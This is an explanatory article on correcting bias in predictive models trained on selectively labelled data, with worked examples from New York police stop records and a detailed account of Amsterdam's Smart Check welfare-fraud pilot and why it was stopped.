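In the file, the model appears biased against white people. A developer could equalise the rates by having the model ignore four out of five white people near crime scenes, chosen at random, much as equalised-odds post-processing does. The model would then target 20 of the 200 innocent white people in the file, or 10 per cent, the same rate as for Black people. But the original model was fair across the city, and the correction would make it unfair, targeting 2 per cent of innocent white people there and 10 per cent of innocent Black people.

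Kallus and Zhou call the gap that remains after a correction *residual unfairness*, and show that it equals

(white rate in file − white rate in city) − (Black rate in file − Black rate in city)

Here that is (10 − 2) − (10 − 10), or 8 points. The first bracket is large because officers gave most white people the benefit of the doubt, so the innocent white people in the file look riskier than innocent white people in general.

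In the clearest case, selection makes innocent white people in the file look riskier than those outside it, and innocent Black people in the file look safer than those outside it. Kallus and Zhou prove that if this holds at every cut-off, any model corrected on the file will be unfair to Black people unless it targets everybody or nobody. But police who want to find weapons would probably pick riskier-looking people from both groups. The result then holds only for some range of cut-offs, and only if the officers were sufficiently more selective with white people.

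There is no residual unfairness if selection depends on race alone. If officers had stopped half of all Black people and a tenth of all white people at random, the data would contain a random sample of each group, and the error rates measured for each would be accurate. Which group is disadvantaged also depends on how selection works. Kallus and Zhou took data on credit card customers and removed the tenth with the lowest incomes. Correcting a model for fairness on the remaining data would disadvantage younger customers over a wide range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the correction would disadvantage older customers.

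For New York, they trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected weapon possession, to predict whether a search would find a weapon. The features included the precinct, the person's sex and 30 possible reasons for suspicion. They corrected the model on these records, then estimated its error rates for the whole city by weighting the records to match the racial make-up of each precinct's residents. These are the shares of innocent people whom each corrected model would wrongly target:

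| | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% |
| White, in the city | 11% | 15% |
| Black, in the city | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, in the city | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, in the city | 20% | 22% |
| Other, in the city | 16% | 17% |

The size of these gaps is uncertain. The weights adjust only for race and precinct. Kallus and Zhou assume that stopped people otherwise resemble residents of the same race and precinct, even in the reasons for suspicion. But an officer records a suspicious bulge because it helped prompt the stop, and most residents don't have one. The results table also omits the uncorrected model, so we cannot tell whether the corrections narrowed a larger gap.

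Weights of this kind can also fix the model. In the imagined city, counting each white person away from a crime scene nine times restores the correct rate of 10 per cent. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing could not do this because it uses only group and label, while these weights depend on a person's other features. These weights also require information about the people missing from the file. A lender has this if it keeps refused applications, but a police force has no list of the people it didn't stop.

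### Bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that when police bias leads to more stops of one group, a model trained on the records can learn that people in that group are less likely to commit crimes. This is the opposite of what many people assume. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the usual argument that if the police stopped more people with an immigrant background, a system trained on the records will learn that such people are more likely to commit crimes.

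In their model, officers also act on things that the file leaves out, such as how nervous somebody seems. An officer searches a person if

chance of contraband ≥ c − τR

where c is the cost of a search relative to the value of a find, R is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white person, and τ is the officer's bias. With c at 0.20 and τ at 0.15, the officer searches white people who have at least a 20 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black people who have at least a 5 per cent chance.

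In a hypothetical example, 300 white and 300 Black people have records that look identical. In each group, 100 are very nervous and 40 of them carry contraband, 100 are slightly nervous and 10 carry it, and 100 are calm and one carries it, so the true rate of carrying contraband is 17 per cent in both groups. Officers search only the very nervous white people, and find contraband on 40 per cent of them. The table shows the results for Black people at three levels of bias, and the risk that a model would learn from each of three labels.

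| Bias (τ) | Black people searched | Contraband found, among those searched | Searched | Searched and contraband found, among all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% | 33% | 13.3% |
| 0.15 | 200 | 25% | 67% | 16.7% |
| 0.20 | 300 | 17% | 100% | 17.0% |

A model trained on search results overestimates everybody's risk, because officers chose to search people who were behaving suspiciously. The more biased the officers are against Black people, the more Black people they search who are behaving calmly, and the closer the model's estimate for Black people comes to the truth. At a τ of 0.15, the model predicts a risk of 25 per cent for Black people and 40 per cent for white people. An automated rule that searched everyone with a predicted risk above 30 per cent would search only white people.

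Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. They prove that, under their assumptions, a Black person's predicted risk never rises as the officers become more biased. The theorem only compares more biased officers with less biased ones, so it doesn't establish that the resulting model is fair.

Bias reversal requires selective labels, a lower search threshold for one group, and information that officers use but the data lack. Without that extra information, everybody with the same record has the same chance of carrying contraband, so bias changes how many people officers search but not how often they find something. The theorem also assumes that officers record their finds honestly, and that the model can use race or infer it from other features. If it cannot, the effect may go either way. The result still holds under fairly mild conditions when officers make random errors of judgement,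 but Rambachan and Roth note that it might not hold under other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping.

The same reasoning applies to hiring. If a manager sets a higher bar for Black applicants, those hired will tend to be stronger in ways their applications do not record. A model trained on employees' performance will then rate Black applicants more highly. Conversely, if an institution has favoured a group, a model trained on the results may rate that group's members lower.

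### The choice of label

In the last two columns of the table, the predicted figure for Black people follows the familiar pattern of rising with bias. This happens when a model is trained to predict who gets searched, because it learns to reproduce the officers' decisions. It also happens when the developer counts everyone the officers didn't search as carrying nothing. The admissions and callback records in earlier sections resemble the "searched" column because their label is the human decision itself, so we should expect models trained on them to inherit bias.

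An arrest record works much like the final column, because someone the police never stop is unlikely to have one. Arrests also depend on further decisions by officers. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that arrest is a flawed measure of reoffending. It found a bias in data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, similar to the bias earlier studies estimated in arrests, but it acknowledges that this similarity is not conclusive proof of the cause.

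Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on New York records of over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the file. To simulate bias, they cancelled the searches that seemed least likely to find contraband, with a lower cutoff for Black people. They then trained models on each of the three labels. As the simulated bias grew, fewer Black people fell in the top half of predicted risk when the label was contraband found among those searched, but more did with the other two labels.

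This confirms that the effect appears in realistic data when officers follow the assumed rule, but it doesn't test whether real officers follow it. A common test compares hit rates, the shares of searches that find something. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) compared them for drivers in nine US states. Searches of Hispanic drivers succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, which suggests that officers searched Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence. Hit rates for Black and white drivers were similar, but a hit rate is an average over all searches, including the obvious ones, so similar rates can hide different thresholds for searching.

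### Which way to correct

Both studies used the New York stop records, but Kallus and Zhou gave the model the officer's reasons for the stop, while Rambachan and Roth withheld them. If officers act only on recorded information, the model can estimate each person's risk correctly, and the problem is measuring error rates on the wrong mix of people. If officers also act on unrecorded information, the risk estimates themselves are wrong, by different amounts for each group. Both problems can occur together.

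Whether a correction narrows or widens the gap between predictions for Black and white people therefore depends on the label as well as on the officers' prejudice. With the officers whose τ is 0.15, a model trained on whether contraband was found predicts a risk of 25 per cent for Black people and 40 per cent for white people, although the true rates are equal. A fixed rule that always gives extra weight to favourable records of Black people would widen that gap. A model trained on whether a person was searched predicts 67 per cent for Black people and 33 per cent for white people, so the same rule would narrow the gap.

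The data determine the direction of the correction in reweighing. It would bring both groups to 30 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, whether or not the groups really differed.

### Estimating who is missing

Studies of police violence show that it is hard to establish how officers choose whom to stop. Suppose officers encounter 100 white and 100 minority civilians. They stop 40 of the white civilians and use force on 6, and stop 80 of the minority civilians and use force on 12. In the stop records, the rate of force is 15 per cent for both groups, but minority civilians face force twice as often per encounter.

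Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, correct the comparison by multiplying the ratio of the two rates in the records by a *bias factor*:

bias factor = odds that a stop involves a minority civilian / odds that an encounter does

In the example, this is (80/40) / (100/100), or 2. Zhao and colleagues' analysis of New York stops suggests that ignoring selection may understate the effect of race on the risk of police force by a factor of 10 or more. But nobody counts encounters, so they had to estimate the number from surveys. One of these covers the whole country, and another covers an area larger than the city.

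In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) used New York stops from 2003 to 2013 to vary two assumptions together: how much officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, and whether officers on similar patrols are equally likely to encounter minority civilians. When they assumed a plausible level of discrimination in stops, they found a substantial racial disparity in the use of force. But small differences in whom officers encounter could produce the same disparity without any discrimination in the use of force. They do not claim that these differences exist, but most patrol areas are mixed enough to make them possible.

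Analysts can sometimes improve a model without knowing how the selection worked. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give a test for whether some other algorithm would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. If the existing algorithm fails the test, their method constructs a better one. This works when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means statistical parity. They have not yet published applications to real data.

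### Collecting more data

An institution can also collect some of the missing data by accepting people it would normally refuse. In the lending simulation, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* tested a method that predicts the missing labels and lends to some uncertain applicants to learn more. The method reduced the gap in true positive rates to 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a method with access to every label, but the lender's gains were about 60 per cent lower than with the method that ignored fairness. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) also guides the collection of new data to correct a biased training set. The police equivalent would be to search people without grounds for suspicion, which American law does not allow in an ordinary street stop.

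New data helps only if its labels are right. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), which discusses biased policing data among other cases, argues that adding records from excluded groups is the right remedy if selection bias is the only bias. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) tested what happens when the labels are biased too. They compared five strategies for *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which cases to label next. One picked cases at random, and another, *uncertainty sampling*, picked the cases with the least certain predictions. The other three were also designed to reduce unfairness.

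One experiment used the US census file from earlier sections, in which about 11 per cent of women and 31 per cent of men have a high recorded income. Li and colleagues created a second set of labels by switching randomly chosen women from low to high income until the two rates matched, and treated these as the deserved labels. Each strategy began with ten recorded labels and added one at a time until it had 200. With a strategy designed for fairness, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank on the recorded labels but grew on the deserved ones.

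The proportions in the file help to explain this. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is right for 89 per cent of them on the recorded labels, but only 69 per cent on the deserved ones. With more data, it can learn this pattern more thoroughly. The model also appears to serve women better than men, so a strategy that collects extra records for the worse-served group will collect them for men.

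Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,471 Twitter posts that crowd workers had checked for offensive language. For each post, they compared the label from the worker most biased against African American English with a more careful label. In both experiments, uncertainty sampling looked like the fairest of the five strategies on the biased labels but was the least fair on the better ones.

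The label bias in these experiments was extreme. In the census file, nearly two-thirds of the women who deserved the favourable label did not have it, and the Twitter labels were a deliberate worst case. The results show that collecting data can backfire, but not how often it does. Extra police searches would add reliable labels if the model predicts contraband and officers record their finds honestly. If the model predicts arrests across the whole population, extra patrols in the same neighbourhoods would add more arrests there and make those residents look even riskier.

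## Amsterdam's welfare model: re-weighting in a live pilot

Most of the corrections so far ran on stored or simulated data, where mistakes harmed nobody. Amsterdam tried one on real welfare applicants. In 2019 the city began developing *Smart Check*, a model that selected applications for closer investigation. An early version was harsher on migrants, so the city re-weighted the training records and then ran the new version on live applications.

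We know the case in unusual detail because the city opened its files to Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse's tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the accompanying story, which Lighthouse wrote with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

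Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam also had a warning about technical fixes from Goedhart, a researcher who finished comparing fairness algorithms at the city in October 2020. Goedhart concluded that the formulas "don't always deliver on their promises" and that much depends on the quality of the initial dataset, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* from CBS, the Dutch statistics office.

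### What the model learned from

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. According to the city, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening, and hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations.

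The developers trained an *explainable boosting machine* on 3,400 past investigations. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

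These training records had both faults from the earlier sections. They covered only people whom staff had chosen to investigate, much as the police file covered only people whom officers had stopped. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. The label was also a matter of judgement, unlike an exam's pass mark or whether a search finds a weapon. The city admitted that its staff could interpret "worth investigating" in different ways.

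### Four measures of one model

Lighthouse published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A positive here is a flag, the unfavourable outcome, so a false positive is an applicant whom the model wrongly flagged.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (flagged, among those not worth investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
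| False discovery rate (wrong, among those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last because its flags against them were more often wrong.

The percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts behind them. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, they come to:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
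| Worth investigating, flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Worth investigating, not flagged | 261 | 243 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Not worth investigating, not flagged | 393 | 226 |

So 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others had the label "worth investigating". As long as these recorded rates differ, an imperfect model cannot score equally on everything. Among the people it flags,

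wrong flags / right flags = (false positive rate / true positive rate) × (number not worth investigating / number worth investigating)

The last fraction is 530/470, or 1.13, for Dutch applicants and 403/597, or 0.68, for non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch error rates to match the Dutch ones, so that the model flagged 44 per cent of those worth investigating and 26 per cent of the rest in both groups. It would flag 265 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants correctly and 104 wrongly. Mistakes would make up 28 per cent of the flags for non-Dutch applicants and nearly 40 per cent for Dutch applicants, so the gap in the false discovery rate would grow from 6 percentage points to 11.

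Lighthouse slightly overstates the problem when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. The arithmetic rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, and a model with no errors would have a false positive rate and a false discovery rate of zero for every group. Smart Check was far from that, since it missed more than half of the Dutch applications that were worth investigating.

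The conflict between the four measures also depends on the labels. If staff were quicker to label non-Dutch applications suspicious, Dutch and non-Dutch applications might actually deserve that label at equal rates, and a model that recovered those true rates could satisfy all four measures. The city had no second set of labels to check this against.

### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise what Lighthouse calls the *false positive share* (the second row of the table of measures). An unwarranted investigation is stressful and can delay money that a family needs, and the city wanted each group to carry the same share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

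That is a sensible account of the harm, but the measure divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications do contain errors. Suppose the city had got the share to 15 per cent for both groups, or 150 people wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 530 are not worth investigating, so 28 per cent of them would be flagged. The same 150 would be 37 per cent of the 403 such non-Dutch applicants, so an honest applicant would still run a higher risk of being flagged if they were not Dutch.

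The measure is also bias-preserving in Wachter and colleagues' sense, because a model that copied the staff's labels exactly would have no false positives in any group.

### Re-weighting by nationality

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

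The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found nearly the reverse. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal would explain why a model trained on caseworkers' investigations leaned the other way, if caseworkers sent Dutch applicants and women to the investigators on weaker evidence. The lower recorded rate for Dutch applicants, 47 per cent against 60 for non-Dutch applicants, is consistent with this. But it is equally possible that investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, or that non-Dutch applicants made more errors on the forms. Neither the city nor Lighthouse tested which explanation was correct.

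To correct the model, the city gave more weight to Western applicants labelled worth investigating and to non-Western applicants labelled not worth investigating, and less weight to the other two combinations. Kamiran and Calders's formula would shift the weights in the same direction. On the same applications as before, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

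The correction did not help men, whom the model still wrongly flagged more often. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as expected from the arithmetic above. The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and the re-weighting widened that gap too. The city did not notice because it left parenthood out of its bias analysis.

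Lighthouse measured the effect on parents but did not trace its cause. One likely explanation is that nationality was not among the model's 15 features, so the weights could not simply lower every non-Western applicant's score. They could only change how much the model relied on features correlated with nationality, which other groups share. Suppose frequent moves are more common among migrants and earlier benefits are more common among parents. A model trained to rely less on moves may rely more on earlier benefits, which would shift some of the mistaken flags from migrants to parents.

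Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that the correction could also miss bias against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of Western men, 15 per cent of Western women, 15 per cent of non-Western men and 5 per cent of non-Western women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10 per cent for each sex and each nationality group. The model would pass a check on one characteristic at a time, although it wrongly flags two of the groups three times as often as the other two. Developers therefore have to choose in advance which characteristics and combinations to check.

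### The pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, though the city's own pages give an April start. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes the procedure. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating. If it did, a second officer investigated, and a third member of staff decided on the benefit. Income support staff handled unflagged applications and could still refer one to enforcement if something looked wrong.

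In the live pilot, Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the gap that the city had closed. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. Lighthouse found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, too. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model mostly led to more, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to be worth investigating than those flagged by caseworkers.

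The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This account of the model's performance is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's, which is better supported because Lighthouse published its figures and code, while the city's summary gives no numbers. But Lighthouse's figures came from the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse also notes that the model had entirely replaced the old screening during the pilot, so any comparison with caseworkers had to use applicants from a different period.

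Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why the gaps reversed

The city first ran the original model and the re-weighted one on the same older applications. Re-weighting closed the nationality gap but not the gap between men and women, and the model still flagged too many men. Women were disadvantaged only when the city ran the re-weighted model on new applications. The weights alone cannot have caused this reversal, because they were the same in both runs.

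Biased training labels alone cannot explain why the re-weighted model looked fair on the older applications but unfair in the pilot, because it had learned from the same labels in both cases. Something else must have changed between the two tests, or the difference was partly luck. The biased labels may well be the reason the first model was harsher on migrants, and they limit how good any version could be.

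**The threshold.** Lighthouse blames part of the poor performance on the cut-off of 0.56, and the reasoning is sound. When a model learns from records in which half the cases are worth investigating, its scores are too high for a population in which far fewer are. Brown and Dai, in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, describe the simplest version of the problem. In *label shift*, the share of people with each label changes between training and use, but people with the same label still look alike. If the share fell from 50 per cent to 7, the correction would be

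true odds = odds from the score × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.5 / 0.5)

A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27, which the correction reduces to 0.096, or a chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These figures are rough because the 7 per cent is the share whom caseworkers flagged, not the share who had made errors, and because the people they chose to investigate probably differ from other applicants in more than the label.

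A higher threshold would have cut the number of investigations, but it would not have changed the order in which the model ranked people, so it could not have fixed a poor ranking. Its effect on the gaps between groups is harder to predict because their scores can cluster at different points. A model that wrongly flags more women at one threshold may wrongly flag more men at another, so the city would have had to repeat the whole fairness test.

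More than a year separated the older applications from the pilot, and the first set dates from the pandemic. If the mix of people applying had changed, the features might no longer have indicated what they did in the training records. Brown and Dai's experiments offer some reassurance. They trained models on artificial data and US census records, with and without corrections such as reweighing, then changed the true share of favourable labels in the test data. Most of the methods still performed well. But the artificial task was easy, since a single cut-off on the score would classify about 93 per cent of people correctly, and the experiments changed only how common each label was, whereas a city's applicants can change in many other ways.

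The pilot counted a flag as a false positive when an enforcement officer rejected it. The city was therefore judging the model by the officers' decisions, and if officers were prejudiced against non-Dutch applicants, the model would appear to wrongly flag fewer of them than it did. Suppose the model flags 100 out of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 100 out of 1,000 others, and 40 in each group really need investigating. Officers correctly clear the other 60 Dutch applicants, but they clear only 45 of the 60 non-Dutch ones and send 15 to an undeserved investigation. The city would record wrong flags for 6 per cent of Dutch applicants and 4.5 per cent of the others. It would conclude that the model was biased against the Dutch, although the model had treated both groups alike and the officers had wronged 15 non-Dutch applicants.

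In Brown and Dai's experiments, a model trained with reweighing could be fair on the true labels but look unfair on test labels that contained errors in both directions, with favourable labels wrongly given in one group and wrongly withheld in the other. Amsterdam's finding that caseworkers wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals is open to the same doubt, because staff also decided which of the caseworkers' flags were wrong.

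A constant prejudice would not produce a reversal between the two tests, but a change in how officers judged might. Nothing was at stake for the applicants when officers reviewed the older applications, whereas in the pilot the officers were deciding whether to start an investigation. The city trained staff and instructed them not to trust the model too much, but how well this worked cannot be judged from Lighthouse's totals, because each group's total would look the same whether the applicants or the officers had changed. To find out which changed, the city could compare the features of the two sets of applicants and have the same officers judge a mixture of old and new files without knowing which was which.

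The pilot was small for testing whether the model treated men and women differently. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and, at a rate 22 per cent higher, about 98 of the women. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, in about 15 per cent of such pilots. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men instead, chance would produce a 22 per cent gap or larger in only about 4 per cent of pilots. The caseworkers had flagged about 7 per cent of people in all, rightly or wrongly, so 80 wrongly flagged men is probably more realistic than 160.

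This partly explains how Lighthouse could report that bias had returned while the city called its analysis inconclusive. The counts for men and women differed, but perhaps not by enough to show that the model was at fault. Lighthouse describes the nationality gap as substantial, so it may be harder to attribute to chance.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" claim the model was not discriminating. The pilot's roughly 1,600 applications were too few to support that claim. On the assumptions above, a pilot would need around 6,400 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 22 per cent. De Koning's team wanted another 12 months, which would have supplied roughly that many at the pilot's pace. The extra data would probably have shown whether the gap was due to chance, but officers would still have supplied the labels.

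### Back to the caseworkers

Two objections to the system would have stood even if the pilot had found no gaps between groups. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and that processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate. In response, the developers dropped age and some other variables but went ahead. In November 2023 De Zwart advised that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

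Stopping the pilot returned the first screening to caseworkers, whom the city's own check had found to be biased in other ways. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". I think his remark fits the statistics but is less fair to the council, which had never claimed the old process was fair. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

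The city last changed the model's register entry in September 2025. The entry lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than staff do.

More worrying evidence about human decisions has since emerged elsewhere in the Dutch system. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports that an internal analysis at UWV, a national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. This is the opposite of the pattern Amsterdam found among its caseworkers. The campaign against profiling also continued in June 2026, when Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and asked public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*).

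Amsterdam planned one experiment that bears directly on the faults in its records. In a letter to the council from about mid-2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink conceded that the city cannot prevent bias altogether, because everybody has some. The letter announced a trial in which enforcement staff would check some people at random, alongside those who had aroused suspicion. Random checks would supply labels for people whom nobody had thought to investigate, which the 3,400 training cases lacked. They would also show whether suspicion falls on some groups with less cause. But the same staff would still decide what counts as an error, so the city would need to test them too, for example by giving them matched files that differ only in the applicant's name.

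## Correcting bias when nobody knows which features carry it

Amsterdam re-weighted its records by nationality alone, and its analysts missed the harm to parents because they had not thought to check for it. Nearly all the standard corrections require someone to choose which attributes to protect, and records that include each person's value on them. An institution may not know which attributes matter and may not have recorded them. An interviewer may mark people down for an accent, which application forms don't record, or for a long gap between jobs, which few developers would list as a sensitive attribute.

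Some definitions of bias depend on a list of protected attributes. The review *Bias in AI systems* counts a system as biased if a fairness measure shows a disparity for some protected attribute, such as race, gender or disability. A panel that rejected everybody with a regional accent could pass that test unless somebody had added accent to the list. A feature can also matter for reasons an outsider would not guess. *Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes* (Bian and Luo, 2024) gives the example of education, which might be a proxy for growing up in a family that preferred boys.

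*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks. Fairness improved significantly in 46 per cent of the scenarios, but in 25 per cent both fairness and predictive performance got worse. The results depended partly on which attribute the researchers chose to protect, so a developer who has tested a method for sex cannot assume it will work for race.

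### Combinations that nobody listed

Suppose a panel considers 200 applicants, 50 from each combination of sex and ethnic group, and accepts these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| Ethnic minority | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The panel accepted everybody in two of the four combinations of sex and ethnicity and nobody in the other two, but the acceptance rate is 50 per cent for each sex and each ethnic group. Whether the developer enters sex or ethnicity, Kamiran and Calders's formula gives every record a weight of 1, so reweighing leaves the data unchanged.

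Entering the combination doesn't help either, because the formula then gives all 200 records a weight of 0.5, and equal weights have no effect. The records that ought to count for more, such as those of accepted minority men, do not exist, so resampling cannot copy them. Massaging could still narrow the gap because it changes labels.

Real panels rarely reject everyone in a group. If this panel had accepted 2 of the 50 minority men, and the overall acceptance rate were still about 50 per cent, re-weighting would give each of those two records a weight of about 12.5. The model would then have only two accepted applications from which to learn what a good application from a minority man looks like.

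Listing more attributes makes this problem worse. The table shows how far a group's recorded acceptance rate could stray by chance from a true rate of 40 per cent if 10,000 applications were divided evenly among the groups. Each range covers 95 per cent of samples.

| Attributes combined | Groups | Records in each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 values) | 2 | 5,000 | ±1 point |
| Also ethnic group (5) | 10 | 1,000 | ±3 points |
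| Also age band (4) | 40 | 250 | ±6 points |
| Also disability (2) | 80 | 125 | ±9 points |
| Also accent (3) | 240 | 42 | ±15 points |
| Also career gap (2) | 480 | 21 | ±21 points |

In a real dataset, the groups would vary in size and many would be empty. Even if the panel treated all 480 groups alike, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would wrongly flag about 24 of them. A developer who searches every combination will therefore find apparent prejudice against some groups where there is none, and will miss real prejudice against groups too small for the test to detect it.

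### Guessing a missing attribute

A developer who knows which attribute matters but has no data on it can try to infer it with a program. For example, American lenders and regulators use surnames and addresses to estimate people's race. This method works poorly for people who changed their surname after marrying somebody of another race.

Wrong guesses about applicants' sex weaken a correction. Suppose a program guesses the sex of each applicant to the panel that accepted 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and is wrong at random a quarter of the time. It labels 75 men and 25 women as men, and the panel accepted 45 per cent of that group. The panel accepted 35 per cent of those labelled as women. A correction based on these labels would therefore start from a gap of 10 points, when the real gap is 20.

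Reweighing by guessed sex then brings the acceptance rate in both of these groups to 40 per cent. By true sex, though, the weighted rates are about 48 per cent for men and 32 per cent for women, so the correction has removed only a quarter of the real gap. A developer who can see only the guesses would think the correction had removed the whole gap.

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) measured this loss for six methods, including reweighing and resampling. The researchers corrupted the race or gender column by set amounts in data on re-offending and credit card defaults. They also collected tweets by 736 American politicians, trained models to predict each politician's party, and used three existing programs to infer gender from social media posts. Their fairness score was the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided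 by the higher group's. A score of 1 means equal rates, and a common American rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

| Politicians' data | Fairness score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.52 |
| Best correction using inferred gender | 0.733 |
| Best correction using true gender | 0.939 |

On all three datasets, every method did better than no correction when the guesses were about 75 per cent accurate, and the researchers advise against using less accurate guesses. Resampling was among the methods most sensitive to wrong guesses. The *disparate impact remover*, which adjusts the other features until they are distributed similarly in both groups, was the least sensitive.

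This is encouraging for an institution that knows about a bias but has no record of the attribute involved, although the politicians' test set had only about 147 people, too few to separate methods with similar scores. The best correction with inferred gender also left the score below 0.8. The researchers could calculate these scores because they knew everybody's true gender, but an employer relying on inferred gender would have to guess whether the correction had worked. The approach also requires somebody to have already identified which attribute to infer.

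### Propose and review

*Metric-Independent Mitigation of Unpredefined Bias in Machine Classification* (Tang, Lu and Li, 2024) addresses the harder problem of bias that nobody has defined in advance. In its "propose-review" framework, Bob holds the data and wants to protect people from discrimination, while Alice wants to train a classifier on that data and sends him proposals for using it. The journal published an erratum in 2025.

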